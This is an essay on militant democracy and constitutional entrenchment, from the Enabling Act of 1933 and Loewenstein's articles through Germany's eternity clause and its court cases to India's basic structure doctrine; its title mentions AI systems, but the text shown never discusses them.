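# Militant democracy and constitutional precommitment against step-by-step subversion, and whether such rules could restrain AI systems

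## What militant democracy is and where it came from

Militant democracy is a democracy's use of legal restrictions, such as party bans, to keep its enemies from winning power by democratic means. The name comes from *Militant Democracy and Fundamental Rights, I* (1937) by Karl Loewenstein, a German lawyer whom the Nazis had driven into exile. West Germany wrote the idea into its 1949 constitution, the Basic Law, and other democracies, including Israel, South Korea and Taiwan, later adopted similar rules. Supporters regard such rules as self-defence, but critics reply that a power to shut a party out of politics is just as useful to a government that merely wants to get rid of its rivals. The argument usually starts from the German parliament's vote on 23 March 1933 to give away its power to make laws.

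### The Enabling Act of 1933

Adolf Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933 at the head of a coalition of Nazis and conservative nationalists. After the election of 5 March, the coalition held 340 of the 647 seats in the Reichstag, the elected chamber (Schneider 1953, *Das Ermächtigungsgesetz vom 24. März 1933*). That was enough to pass ordinary laws, but the Enabling Act altered the constitution. For such a change, the Weimar constitution required two-thirds of all members to attend and two-thirds of those attending to vote in favour.

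The English text of the Enabling Act, in German History in Documents and Images' *The Enabling Act (March 24, 1933)*, opens with a declaration that the Act meets the requirements for altering the constitution. It allows the cabinet to enact national laws on its own. These laws could deviate from the constitution so long as they did not affect the Reichstag and the Reichsrat (the chamber of the states) as institutions. The Act was to lapse on 1 April 1937, or earlier if another cabinet took office.

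None of this looked wholly new at the time. *Ermächtigungsgesetze von 1914 bis 1933 und die SPD*, a 2014 paper by the German parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages), counts eleven earlier enabling acts between 1914 and 1927, most of them responses to war, occupation or inflation. The draft that Wilhelm Frick, the interior minister, described to the cabinet on 15 March 1933 copied the act of December 1923 almost word for word and referred only to "measures". By 20 March it referred to laws, including laws contrary to the constitution. The Reichstag had by then nearly stopped legislating. Schneider counts 98 Reichstag laws in 1930, 34 in 1931 and five in 1932, when the president issued 60 emergency decrees.

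The cabinet minutes of 15 March show ministers working through the arithmetic. Frick explained that 432 members had to attend if the house counted its 81 Communists, but only 378 if it left them out. He preferred not to cancel the Communist seats. A ban on the party would do, and people who still professed communism could go to labour camps. Hermann Göring added that the government could, if necessary, have a few Social Democrats removed from the chamber. (The research service states that the Nazis annulled the Communist seats three days after the election, which is hard to square with Frick's remarks a week later. Either way, no Communist took part in the vote.)

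The obvious danger was a walkout, because attendance would fall below 432 if the Communists, the Social Democrats and only fifteen others stayed away. Frick and his allies therefore moved to change the standing orders so that the house could exclude members who took no part in its work, and members liable to exclusion would count as present. The official record, the Reichstagsprotokolle, sets out the change, which the Reichstag adopted. The constitution's attendance requirement stayed the same, but an ordinary majority could decide who counted as attending by rewriting the standing orders.

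The bill passed by 444 votes to 94. All 94 opponents were Social Democrats. The 81 Communists and 26 other Social Democrats were in custody, in hiding or fleeing, according to the Bundestag's commemorative record *Vor 75 Jahren* (2008). According to USHMM's *Spectators cheer as Hitler leaves for the Reichstag*, the Nazi leadership sent SS troops into the opera house where the Reichstag was meeting. SA men chanted threats outside. The Catholic Centre Party, with 73 seats, voted yes after talks with Hitler. Heinrich Brüning, a former chancellor from that party, later recalled that Hitler and Frick had promised a letter restoring civil liberties, but the letter never arrived.

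The vote met the constitution's requirements for attendance and a two-thirds majority. With 538 members present, the attendance rule was satisfied even without the new standing orders. The 444 yes votes were more than two-thirds of the full 647 members, so the bill would have passed even if every absent member had come and voted no. But fear and false promises had helped produce those yes votes. The arrests also reduced the number of votes the government needed from 432 in a full house to 359 with 538 present. The Centre Party could have blocked the bill in a full house, but the government could have reached 359 without it. Norbert Lammert, then president of the Bundestag, told the commemoration that the treatment of the Communist seats was an open breach of the constitution and that the March election had been neither free nor fair. He rejected the old claim that the Nazis had beaten democracy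 by democratic means.

Lammert quoted the historian Heinrich August Winkler, who argued that the appearance of legality secured the loyalty of the majority and above all of the civil service. The limits written into the Enabling Act achieved nothing. The Reichsrat was abolished in February 1934, and extensions in 1937, 1939 and 1943 kept the Act in force until the Allies repealed it in 1945. According to the Bundestag's *National Socialism (1933–1945)*, the Reichstag adopted seven laws after the Act passed, while the government adopted 986.

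### Loewenstein's two articles

Loewenstein was teaching at Amherst College in Massachusetts when he published his argument in two parts, in June and August 1937. He was puzzled that fascist movements were growing in countries that had little in common. Belgium and the Scandinavian states had no national humiliation to avenge, France and Belgium had long experience of self-government, and the depression was easing. If fascism was one of history's great spiritual movements, he reasoned, resisting it was a waste of effort. But if it was "only a technique for gaining and holding power", a democracy could study the technique and block it piece by piece.

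Loewenstein took the second view and described how the technique worked. The party keeps to the letter of the law, uses every freedom the constitution offers, and wins seats in parliament, which proportional representation makes easier. It uses these platforms to discredit and paralyse democratic institutions. It also builds a private army out of meeting stewards and bodyguards, whose uniforms and drill intimidate opponents and bind the members to one another. When resistance has worn down, the party stages a coup. Coups without this preparation usually failed. Loewenstein listed failed risings in Germany in 1920 and 1923, in Finland, Estonia and elsewhere, and concluded that a determined government with a loyal army could always put one down.

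Weimar Germany was his example of a state that did too little, too late. Bavaria openly defied the 1922 law for the protection of the republic, and hostile courts weakened it. A 1932 ban on political uniforms lasted less than two months. After the election of September 1930, any constitutional amendment against the extremists needed the extremists' votes. Such defences therefore have to be in place before extremists can block them.

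The failure of an earlier ban troubled Loewenstein. Bismarck's Germany had outlawed socialist organisations from 1878 to 1890, but the Social Democrats came back. Loewenstein answered that socialism was an idea, and ideas survive prohibition, whereas fascism was a technique with ideas attached afterwards. His argument relies heavily on this distinction, which his own text weakens. A few pages earlier he had listed fascism's "surprisingly uniform" ideological ingredients, among them antisemitism, hatred of Marxism and the leadership principle. If a movement sincerely holds such beliefs, it may well survive a ban on its uniforms.

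The second article, *Militant Democracy and Fundamental Rights, II* (1937), surveys the laws of eleven European democracies and sorts them into fourteen groups. The broadest measure was the ban on subversive parties, often with confiscation of their property. States also banned political uniforms, private militias and unauthorised military training, and controlled firearms. Governments gained power to restrict provocative marches and meetings. New press and criminal laws punished false rumours, incitement against racial or religious groups, insults to democratic institutions and, in two countries, public praise of political criminals. Parliaments also acted against abuse of their own procedures. Belgium, for example, outlawed resignations staged to force a by-election for propaganda. Other measures protected the army and the civil service from infiltration, kept out foreign propaganda and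 set up a special political police.

Loewenstein approved of nearly all of this, including the political police. He wrote that democracy was at war and had to defend itself "even at the risk and cost of violating fundamental principles". He was willing to call the result a "disciplined" or even an "authoritarian" democracy, at least for a transitional period. He doubted the measures' effectiveness more than their principle. Banned parties returned under new names in Czechoslovakia, France and Romania. Slander was hard to distinguish from fair political criticism, and courts had no settled way of doing so. Even the best statute would fail if the authorities lacked the will to enforce it. He did object on principle to a Swiss bill that outlawed the Communists by name, because it abandoned equality before the law.

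Loewenstein offered no rule that would have let Estonia's president act but stopped Austria's chancellor, Engelbert Dollfuss, and this is a stronger objection than any he raised himself. Estonia's president used emergency powers against a fascist movement, then governed through a single party, which Loewenstein accepted as a passing phase. Dollfuss outlawed subversive movements of all political leanings in May 1933. Nine months later he crushed the Social Democrats, who were loyal to the constitution, and set up a one-party state. The two governments had begun with much the same tools, and Loewenstein could tell them apart only by his reading of their intentions.

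### The devices in the Basic Law

The Basic Law was meant to create a democracy whose freedoms nobody could use to destroy it, and it gave the gravest decisions to a new Federal Constitutional Court. Most of its provisions against such abuse protect the "free democratic basic order", the core of human dignity, democracy and the rule of law.

- Article 9(2) prohibits associations that oppose the constitutional order; the federal or a state government issues the ban, and the administrative courts can review it.
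- Article 18 lets the Constitutional Court strip a person of certain rights, free speech among them, for using those rights to fight the free democratic basic order. As of 2022 the court had never done so.
- Article 20(4), an addition of 1968, gives every German the right to resist anyone who sets out to abolish the constitutional order, if no other remedy is available.
- Article 21(2) declares unconstitutional any party that seeks to undermine or abolish the free democratic basic order or to endanger the state's existence, and only the Constitutional Court can make that finding.
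- Article 79(3), the "eternity clause", forbids any amendment that touches certain principles, including human dignity, democracy and the federal structure.

The eternity clause responds most directly to the Enabling Act of March 1933. The Weimar constitution set only a voting threshold for amendments, while the Basic Law also restricts their content. Together with Article 80, which limits the delegation of law-making to the government, the clause rules out a new enabling act. It is less certain that such a clause would have saved the Weimar Republic. The legal scholar Christian Bickenbach, quoted by the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, thinks that even more votes against the Act would probably not have prevented the Nazi takeover. A court ruling against the Act would have faced the same difficulty, because the police and the party militias were on the government's side.

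### Before and after the enemy takes office

By March 1933 it was too late to ban the Nazi party, because the Nazis were running the government. The only barrier left was the rule for amending the constitution. Militant democracy works at an earlier stage, when its targets are still trying to get into office. Constitutional rules meant to limit the damage once such people hold office are called militant constitutionalism.

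Caruso and Stambulski (2026), in *Symposium on Militant Constitutionalism Part I*, use "militant constitutionalism" mainly for the work of judges who strike down measures that weaken the rule of law. Eternity clauses, term limits and demanding amendment procedures serve the same purpose through the constitution's text. A party ban usually needs a parliamentary majority willing to legislate for it, while resistance to a sitting government needs judges willing to rule against it. That gives the government a reason to take over judicial appointments and discipline. Caruso and Stambulski think courts will lose this contest unless citizens mobilise to support them.

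They also explain why attention has moved towards the later stage. Interwar extremists were fairly easy to identify. Hitler, for example, told a court in 1930 that his party would use legal means to turn the constitution into something entirely different. Today's authoritarians mostly present themselves as the true democrats, and their aims may become clear only after they win.

Once in office, they may stage a coup or subvert democracy step by step. A coup breaks the law at a moment everyone can recognise, and soldiers, judges and officials then have to choose a side. Step-by-step subversion dismantles democratic checks through many measures, each lawful or nearly so, that would be rejected if proposed together. The events of 1933 had elements of both. The decree, altered standing orders and constitutional amendment followed one another step by step, but within less than a month and alongside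 mass arrests. Loewenstein treated the legal phase as preparation for a coup. When no coup is planned, the process can take years, and there may never be a day when people clearly ought to raise the alarm.

### Four questions to ask of any device

Whether a protective rule can cope with that kind of change depends largely on what act or fact brings it into play (the trigger), who may invoke it (the applicant), who decides whether someone has broken it (the guardian), and who can change it or get around it.

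The Czechoslovak law of October 1933, which Loewenstein admired more than any other, shows how much the answers matter. The trigger was any party activity "apt to endanger" the unity, the democratic form or the safety of the state. The applicant was the government, which could act on its own opinion that the danger existed. The guardian was the Supreme Administrative Tribunal, which made the final decision on whether a ban was legal. The law made it an offence to re-establish a banned party, yet followers of the banned German National Socialists regrouped as the Sudeten German party and won 44 seats in 1935, one fewer than the largest Czech party. The government also bypassed the constitution with its defence act of 1936, an ordinary statute that set aside constitutional guarantees. Loewenstein conceded that in normal times this would have required a constitutional amendment, but he defended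 it because of the emergency.

The Weimar amendment rule failed at a different point. It clearly applied to any bill that altered the constitution, but the Reichstag, the body it was supposed to restrain, judged for itself whether it had met the threshold. A simple majority could vote to count an absent deputy as present.

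## How and why a constitution binds later majorities

Germany's eternity clause, adopted in 1949, still limits what parliament may do, however many of its members want a change, and most of today's voters were born after it was adopted. Holmes (1988) asks in *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy* why a founding generation should have such power over later ones. The best-known answer is precommitment, in which people restrict their future choices because they foresee a temptation they may not resist.

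### Ulysses and his crew

In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He orders his crew to tie him to the mast and to ignore his pleas until the ship has passed the island. In *Constitutional Precommitment Revisited* (2009), the philosopher János Kis explains why this counts as self-control. Ulysses is lucid when he gives the order, and he knows he will be irrational when he tries to cancel it. He rules out one particular act, swimming to the island. His instructions are exact, so the crew have nothing to decide and are carrying out his considered wish.

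Spinoza applied the story of Ulysses to monarchs. He described the fundamental laws of a state as the king's permanent decrees, so ministers who refuse an order that breaks those laws are still obeying the king, just as Ulysses' comrades obeyed him by leaving him tied. The Norwegian political theorist Jon Elster used the same idea in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979) and quotes Spinoza's passage in *Ulysses Unbound* (2000). On this view, a people that knows it is prone to panic writes its basic principles into a constitution at a calm moment and lets judges strike down laws that violate them.

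By 2000 Elster had changed his mind. In the preface to his later book, he credits the historian Jens Arup Seip, who had objected that in politics people "never try to bind themselves, only to bind others". Elster found this too stark, but closer to the truth than his earlier view. He pointed out that Ulysses also put wax in his rowers' ears. A party that writes a constitution while it holds a majority can likewise constrain its rivals, for instance by entrenching its economic programme shortly before it expects to lose power. A rule is more plausibly precommitment if it hampers its authors as much as their opponents.

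Pelc (2026), in *Ulysses Unbound*, an essay that shares Elster's title, raises another difficulty. The shipmates must decide whether to trust the Ulysses who asked to be tied to the mast or the one who later asks to be released. In the poem this is easy, since everyone knows what the Sirens do. It is harder in politics, because the members of a new majority who want to change an old rule sound as if they have reconsidered it, not as if they are under a spell.

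### Rules that enable and rules that restrain

Holmes defends constitutional precommitment without assuming that anyone will lose their reason. As Kis summarises the argument, individuals cannot act together until they have settled how to decide, and they will settle nothing else if the procedure is always open to challenge. By fixing the procedure in advance, founders enable later majorities to make decisions they otherwise could not. In March 1933, the Reichstag's majority redefined who counted as present, which showed how little a voting rule is worth once the winners can rewrite it.

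The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron replies that this is not precommitment. A voting procedure allows whatever wins the vote, whereas Ulysses blocked a particular act. Holmes's argument is therefore strong for election dates, voting rights and the rules of parliament, but it gives little support to a clause that protects federalism, because a people could make decisions well without states.

In *The Core of the Case Against Judicial Review*, Waldron (2006) also attacks the comparison with Ulysses. He argues that a society that writes free speech into its constitution has not agreed on what free speech requires, so judges who choose one reading are not holding anybody to an earlier promise. The judges disagree too, and the US Supreme Court settles its disagreements by majority vote. Waldron thinks the Ulysses model can justify protection against "aberrations" but not against changes of mind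 on matters where people reasonably differ. He also thinks elected legislators have a better claim to settle those matters, because citizens chose them in an equal vote and majority rule favours no outcome in advance. According to Kis, Waldron argued in earlier work that panics pass quickly, so a compulsory delay would deal with them and leave majority rule intact.

Waldron limits this argument to societies whose elections and legislatures are in reasonably good order and most of whose members respect rights. A government that rigs the electoral system destroys that condition. His argument is therefore much stronger against judges who settle abortion law for everyone than against a rule that keeps elections free. It still has some force against such a rule, because people disagree in good faith about constituency boundaries and voting systems. A government bent on staying in power can present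 its plans as one more opinion in that debate.

Kis thinks Waldron's objections would disqualify parliaments along with courts, because representatives are a tiny part of the citizenry, their majority may disagree with most voters, and they take no binding instructions. Kis compares procedures instead of contrasting a sane Ulysses with an enchanted one. He argues that citizens have reason to bind themselves to whichever procedure is more likely to produce correct decisions. A single voter has almost no chance of changing the result and so has little reason to study a complicated bill, while a representative has time, expert advice and a vote that may change the result. This is a good argument for parliaments over constant referendums. It is less complete for courts, whose members voters cannot dismiss, and it leaves open whether a given restriction improves decisions.

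### When a lock is worth having

In *Balancing Unconstitutional Constitutional Amendments*, Çapar (2024) argues that amendment should remain possible because the people who write constitutions are fallible and circumstances change. He quotes the legal philosopher Leslie Green's warning against "ratchet-like institutions that turn inevitable errors into incorrigible ones". A rule that entrenches part of a constitution stops good changes as well as bad ones, so it is worth having only if the harm it prevents exceeds the good it blocks.

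Suppose there is a 50% chance that, within a generation, some government will try to amend the constitution to stay in power indefinitely, and that success would do 100 points of harm. If a two-thirds requirement for amendments stops 60% of such attempts, it prevents an expected 0.5 × 0.6 × 100 = 30 points of harm. Suppose also that ordinary majorities would have passed ten useful amendments in that time, each worth 4 points, and that the requirement blocks half of them. That loses 5 × 4 = 20 points of benefit. With these invented numbers, the requirement has a net benefit of 10 points, but small changes to them would reverse the result.

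| Assumptions | Harm prevented | Good blocked | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% chance of an attempt; lock stops 60% | 30 | 20 | +10 |
| 20% chance of an attempt; lock stops 60% | 12 | 20 | −8 |
| 50% chance of an attempt; lock stops 20% | 10 | 20 | −10 |

The last row describes a country where a would-be autocrat can usually win two-thirds of the seats. There, the lock seldom obstructs the autocrat it was meant to stop, but it still obstructs ordinary reformers, who rarely win that many seats.

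A score of 100 may also be too low. A country that loses free elections loses its means of correcting every other mistake, which is a reason to entrench the rules that let voters change the government. Entrenching a tax rate has no such benefit. *Democratic Revisability and the Legitimacy of Constitutional Entrenchments* also distinguishes between the things a constitution might entrench, considering separately whether entrenching democratic procedures, rights, cultural traditions and economic goals can make ordinary laws more legitimate.

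### Winning twice in a row

Waldron suggests delay as a remedy for panics. Some constitutions impose this delay by requiring parliament to pass an amendment twice, with a general election in between. If a bloc has a 40% chance of winning each election and the two results are independent, its chance of winning both is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. The rule seems to cut the danger from 40% to 16%.

The 16% figure assumes that the second election is as open as the first. But the winner governs in between, and in many countries an ordinary majority can redraw constituencies, replace election officials and put allies in charge of state broadcasting. If such measures raise the bloc's chance of winning the second election to 70%, its chance of amending the constitution is 0.4 × 0.7, or 28%. At 90%, it is 36%. If the bloc can guarantee that it wins the second election, its chance returns to 40% and the rule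 only delays it. Even without manipulation, 16% is probably too low, because many voters who preferred the bloc once will still prefer it a few years later.

The 16% figure also applies to only one pair of elections. Over six elections, a bloc with a steady 40% chance of winning each one has about a 50% chance of winning two in a row. If winning one election raises its chance in the next to 70%, the chance of two wins in a row rises to 76%. A double-vote rule therefore needs other rules that keep electoral law, the election commission and public broadcasting out of the government's control between the votes.

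### Amending the amendment rule

A rule that restricts amendments can also fail if the rule itself is easy to amend. Suppose Article 10 of a constitution limits presidents to two terms, and Article 11 forbids any amendment of Article 10, but nothing protects Article 11. A party with enough votes for an ordinary amendment can lawfully repeal Article 11 first and then Article 10. If Article 11 instead requires three-quarters of the votes to change Article 10, but can itself be changed with two-thirds, then two-thirds is enough to change both.

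If an entrenchment clause does not protect itself, a later majority could repeal it first and then amend the rule it protected. Suber, in *Entrenchment, Self-Entrenchment, and Disentrenchment of the Amendment Clause Itself*, closes this gap with the wording "Neither rule R nor this sentence shall be amended", which he calls self-entrenchment. Germany's eternity clause lists the principles of Articles 1 and 20 and the federal structure but does not list itself, so anyone who wants to block the two-step route there has to argue that the clause protects itself by implication.

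The Danish legal theorist Alf Ross doubted that a rule could govern its own amendment. Suppose a constitution's only amendment clause requires a two-thirds vote, and two-thirds of parliament vote to replace it with a clause that requires a simple majority. The new clause owes its validity to the old one. Yet under the old clause an amendment is valid only with two-thirds, and under the new one a simple majority is enough. If legal validity passes from rule to rule as truth passes from premise to conclusion, the conclusion contradicts the premise. Ross also thought that a provision has no meaning to the extent that it refers to itself. According to Clark's *Self-Amendment Paradox*, he concluded that nobody may amend such a clause by the procedure it prescribes.

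Legislatures have amended their amendment clauses despite the contradiction Ross identified, and courts have accepted the results. Much of the contradiction disappears if each clause is valid only until a later one replaces it, because the two then never apply at the same time. Ross's puzzle therefore does little to protect a constitution, and drafters who want to stop a legislature from lowering its own amendment threshold have to prohibit the change expressly. A self-entrenching clause does this, but it leaves no lawful way to correct the protected rule if it turns out to be a mistake.

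### May a democracy exclude its enemies?

Schupmann argues in *Militant Democracy and Political Liberalism* that entrenchment and party bans support each other. If a constitution permits any amendment that wins enough votes, the state can hardly ban a party for planning to propose one. An eternity clause rules out certain aims, which gives a ban its legal basis.

Hans Kelsen, an Austrian jurist whom the Nazis persecuted for his Jewish origins, rejected such defences in 1932 and still rejected them after 1945. He wrote that a democracy that asserts itself against the will of the majority has stopped being a democracy. In his view, democrats should stay true to their flag while the ship sinks, and hope that the ideal of freedom will rise again. Baume and Ragazzoni (2026), in *The Kelsenian Critique of Militant Democracy*, trace this refusal to the foundations of Kelsen's theory. He held that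 nobody can prove a political value to be absolutely right, so the state must give every opinion an equal chance and can only follow the majority when opinions conflict. He trusted debate and compromise to protect minorities. Baume and Ragazzoni consider this too optimistic, especially for religious or linguistic minorities that can never expect to win.

Kelsen's position was less absolute than his image of the sinking ship suggests. He allowed the state to forbid the use of force, so he could have accepted some of the measures in Loewenstein's survey, such as bans on private militias. He admitted that it was hard to distinguish spreading ideas from preparing a coup, but offered no method for doing so. He also insisted that a minority must have a full opportunity to become the majority. A majority that abolishes elections permanently removes that opportunity, so Kelsen's own account of majority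 rule provides a reason to block a vote to abolish them, but not to ban a party for its opinions.

His contemporary Gustav Radbruch started from similar premises but reached a different conclusion. Tinnevelt (2025), in *Militant Constitutionalism and the Paradoxes of Liberalism*, recounts Radbruch's argument that a relativist can tolerate every opinion except one that claims to be absolute. As a test for banning parties, this is far too broad, because many religious parties make absolute claims and have never threatened an election.

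The political theorists Carlo Invernizzi Accetti and Ian Zuckerman revive Kelsen's refusal without his relativism. According to Baume and Ragazzoni, the two theorists object above all to deciding who counts as an enemy. They argue that democratic procedures cannot coherently settle who belongs to the political community, so whoever draws the line does so arbitrarily and may exclude rivals who threaten the government's majority but not democracy. Baume and Ragazzoni answer that Swiss voters democratically drew a line between acceptable and unacceptable speech in a February 2020 referendum, when they extended the anti-racism law to discrimination based on sexual orientation. But the losing side kept its right to vote and its parties, so the example does not show that a majority can fairly decide who may compete for power.

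A better reply is that discretion varies with the trigger, the applicant and the guardian. A court that applies a published test to evidence of violence has much less discretion than the Czechoslovak government had in 1933, when it could act on its own opinion that a party was dangerous. Some discretion remains however the rule is drafted. Baume and Ragazzoni doubt that West Germany's exclusion of far-left sympathisers from the civil service was connected with defending democracy.

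Recent defenders of militant democracy try to narrow the power by specifying what it may protect. Nitzschner's *Democratising militant democracy?* summarises two of them. Alexander Kirshner holds that democrats and anti-democrats share a right to participate. The state may step in only once someone interferes with other people's participation, and only to restore it. This leaves opinions alone, as Kelsen wanted, but by the time the state can act, the offenders may control the police. Bastiaan Rijpkema sees democracy as essentially a process of self-correction, in which voters can always revoke earlier decisions. The state may act against those who would end that process. His test works well against a party that promises to abolish elections, but it is harder to apply to a new electoral map or a new director of state television, since a later parliament could in principle reverse either.

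Schupmann addresses what Rijpkema himself calls a "detection problem". Hungary's Fidesz party kept holding elections while it weakened press freedom and the independence of the courts, and a state that looks only for attacks on political rights may miss this. Schupmann draws on the American philosopher John Rawls and treats basic liberal rights as binding whatever a majority thinks. The state then restricts some political rights to protect more fundamental rights, and no longer seems to attack democracy in the name of democracy. But defending more rights also gives a guardian more occasions to exclude somebody, and Waldron's objection applies again because people disagree about how far free speech or religious liberty extends.

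Nitzschner worries about a bias towards existing institutions. A state that treats its present arrangements as the essence of democracy may repress people who want a different kind of democracy. It could repress people for opposing voting itself, a consequence Rijpkema accepts, and these might include peaceful campaigners who would rather choose legislators by lot.

Schupmann complains that the critics have no answer to a popular party that dismantles democracy lawfully. They recommend better welfare, more persuasion and wider participation, all of which take time. A sceptic could reply that ordinary politics will defeat most such challenges, and that where it fails, special legal measures will fail too. Baume and Ragazzoni quote this reply from the political theorist Jan-Werner Müller, who does not hold the view himself.

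### Why anyone obeys

That retort is a claim about power. Thomas Hobbes had argued that a sovereign cannot bind itself by law, since anyone who can repeal a law can escape it at will. In *Parchment and Politics*, Levinson (2011) asks what takes the place, in politics, of the ropes that tied Ulysses to the mast. Lawyers usually point to the courts. Levinson objects that this leaves open why anyone obeys the courts, because judges have no troops and depend on more powerful people choosing to comply. James Madison feared that written rights would be only "parchment barriers". He predicted that if a rebellion alarmed both the people and the government, no written prohibition would stop them from suspending habeas corpus, the right to challenge one's detention in court.

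Madison's remedy was to give power to officials whose own interests would lead them to defend the constitution. Levinson shows that this works only if the officials' interests stay aligned with the rules and the institutions that empower them are hard to overturn. Madison never explained what would make those institutions hard to overturn. A majority strong enough to ignore a bill of rights could presumably also abolish an upper house. Levinson nevertheless thinks that institutions can become more secure than individual policies. One plausible reason is that a party knows which policy it wants today but cannot tell which institution it will need in ten years, when it may be in opposition.

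Choudhry (2018), in *Resisting democratic backsliding*, develops a related idea from the political scientist Barry Weingast, that a constitution is self-enforcing when political opponents gain more by competing within it than by bringing it down. If a party that has just lost expects to win four elections in ten, and the winners cannot ruin it in the meantime, it usually does better to wait for the next election than to fight now. The tilted election in the earlier example weakens this incentive. Each advantage the winners give themselves lowers what the losers can expect from the next vote, and people who have abused office have more to fear from leaving it.

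Choudhry finds a version of the theory in secret reports that Franz Neumann, Herbert Marcuse and Otto Kirchheimer, three German exiles, wrote for American intelligence in the 1940s. On his reading, a constitution is more stable if it lets parties form along the main social and economic divisions, because the major groups can then pursue their interests through elections. Kirchheimer's report on the judiciary describes how Weimar's courts, though meant to be guardians, treated nationalists more leniently than the left. He believed the Nazis could not have built their terror organisations without that help.

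Tinnevelt considers citizens as well as officials. He starts from the German jurist Ernst-Wolfgang Böckenförde's argument that a liberal state depends on attitudes it cannot guarantee. The state can encourage people to value democracy and the constitution, but if it forces them to, it stops being liberal.

Even willing people need to act at the same time. An official who refuses an unlawful order alone may lose their job, but ten thousand refusing together can make the order impossible to carry out, so each must expect others to refuse too. A clear written rule helps because everyone can see when someone breaks it. Step-by-step subversion may never break a rule so visibly. People who would all march against a cancelled election may well disagree about a new retirement age for judges.

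## Eternity clauses and courts that strike down amendments

A government with enough votes can amend any part of a constitution that stands in its way. Some constitutions therefore put a few principles beyond amendment, and some courts have found such limits in constitutions that do not mention them. In *Towards A Theory of Constitutional Unamendability*, Yaniv Roznai (2017) finds that 17% of constitutions adopted from 1789 to 1944 originally contained an unamendable provision, compared with 27% of those from 1945 to 1988 and 53% of those from 1989 to 2013. Germany's eternity clause is the best-known example, although the Federal Constitutional Court has never used it to strike down an amendment.

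### What Article 79(3) protects

Article 79(3) of Germany's Basic Law forbids amendments that affect the division of the country into states, the states' participation in principle in federal law-making, or the principles laid down in Articles 1 and 20. Article 1 makes human dignity inviolable, acknowledges human rights and binds all three branches of government to the basic rights that follow. Article 20 makes Germany a democratic and social federal state. It derives all state authority from the people, separates the three branches and binds them to the constitution and the law.

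The clause refers to Articles 1 and 20 but not to the articles between them. It protects the rights in those articles, such as free speech and assembly, only so far as dignity, democracy or the rule of law requires them. Another article forbids infringing the essence of a basic right, but the Bundesverfassungsgericht (the Federal Constitutional Court) has held that this guarantee does not bind parliament when it amends the constitution. The clause also requires Germany to keep its division into states, but it does not protect any particular state, so Bremen could merge with Lower Saxony.

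Most German constitutional lawyers think the eternity clause protects itself from repeal, though it does not say so, and no German parliament has tried to repeal it. Some constitutions expressly protect such clauses from amendment, according to ConstitutionNet's *Limitations to constitutional amendments*, but Roznai finds that most do not. In 1989 Portugal's parliament amended the country's list of unamendable principles to drop collective ownership of the means of production, and nobody asked the court to review the change. Roznai would treat every such list as self-protecting, which would rule out the two-step route of repealing the clause and then amending what it protected. He adds that even a repealable clause is useful, because repealing it forces a public debate and may make politicians hesitate. This benefit is modest, since a disciplined two-thirds majority could hold both votes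 in one afternoon.

### The wiretapping judgment of 1970

The clause's first big test before the court concerned an amendment that its drafters defended as a protection for democracy. In 1968 the Bundestag changed Article 10, which guarantees the secrecy of post and telephone calls. The new text allowed the secret services not to tell people they had been under surveillance, if the surveillance served to protect the free democratic basic order or the security of the state. It also allowed a body chosen by parliament to review such cases in place of the courts. The state government of Hesse and a group of lawyers and judges challenged the amendment, arguing that it violated human dignity, the separation of powers and the right to go to court.

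On 15 December 1970 the court upheld the amendment by five votes to three. The majority read Article 79(3) narrowly, as an exception. They held that its purpose was to stop anyone from abolishing the substance of the constitutional order through a formally legal amendment and so legalising a totalitarian regime after the fact. Under this reading, an amendment breaches the clause if it abandons a protected principle, but parliament may modify even a basic principle for good reasons that fit the system as a whole. The majority also relied on militant democracy, reasoning that a state defending its constitution need not tell the constitution's enemies that it is monitoring their communications.

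The court softened the result by interpreting the amendment to require the authorities to inform people of the surveillance afterwards, once doing so would no longer endanger its purpose. It also struck down the part of the accompanying statute that ruled out notice even then, according to *Klass and Others v. Germany*, a later judgment of the European Court of Human Rights on the same law.

The three dissenters, Geller, v. Schlabrendorff and Rupp (1970), would have declared the amendment void. In their view, its wording plainly allowed the authorities never to inform the person concerned, and judges could not save it by reading in a duty that parliament had left out. This objection is strong, because almost no amendment will fail if judges rewrite it to be acceptable before testing it.

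The same disagreement returned in 2004, over an amendment that let the police bug private homes. The Bundesverfassungsgericht (2004) upheld the amendment, although its text did not expressly exempt intimate conversations. The majority reasoned that the amendment had to be read together with the guarantee of dignity, which forbids the state to listen to the "core of private life" however serious the crime. The court then struck down much of the statute implementing the amendment because the statute did not respect that limit. Tolmein (2004) recounts in *Hört uns jemand?* that the complainants welcomed their victory, while the justice ministry announced that the court had confirmed that bugging homes was constitutional.

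Two of the eight judges, Renate Jaeger and Christine Hohmann-Dennhardt, dissented. They argued that the police cannot know whether a conversation is intimate until they listen to it, so the amendment itself permitted what the eternity clause forbids. They wanted the clause to counteract "any gradual chipping away at the cornerstones of our Constitution" and adopted the 1970 dissenters' view that it should resist such a process from the beginning.

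The majority's reading would block a second Enabling Act, but it is much less useful against a series of amendments that each modify a principle without abandoning it. The dissenters' reading works better against small steps, but it would have blocked two amendments that did not lead Germany towards dictatorship.

### India's basic structure doctrine

India's constitution of 1950 has no eternity clause. Article 368 lets Parliament amend it, usually with two-thirds of those voting in each house. In the late 1960s and early 1970s, the Supreme Court and Indira Gandhi's government fought over whether Parliament could use this power to cut back fundamental rights, chiefly to redistribute property. The decisive case began when Kesavananda Bharati, the head of a Hindu monastery, challenged land reforms in Kerala.

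In April 1973, India's Supreme Court ruled by seven votes to six in *Kesavananda Bharati v. State of Kerala* that Parliament may amend any article of the constitution but may not alter its "basic structure". Chief Justice Sikri listed the supremacy of the constitution, republican and democratic government, secularism, the separation of powers and federalism as parts of that structure, but other judges in the majority gave different lists.

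The idea came partly from Germany. Justice Khanna, whose vote was decisive, quoted the German scholar Dietrich Conrad's statement that an amending body "cannot by its very structure change the fundamental pillars supporting its constitutional authority". Within days of the judgment, the government passed over three senior judges who had ruled against it and appointed one of the dissenters, A. N. Ray, as chief justice.

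The doctrine's hardest test began in June 1975, when a court in Allahabad found that Gandhi had broken electoral law and annulled her 1971 election to Parliament. Later that month her government declared an emergency and began arresting its opponents. In August Parliament passed the 39th Amendment, which removed disputes about the prime minister's election from the ordinary courts and declared Gandhi's election valid.

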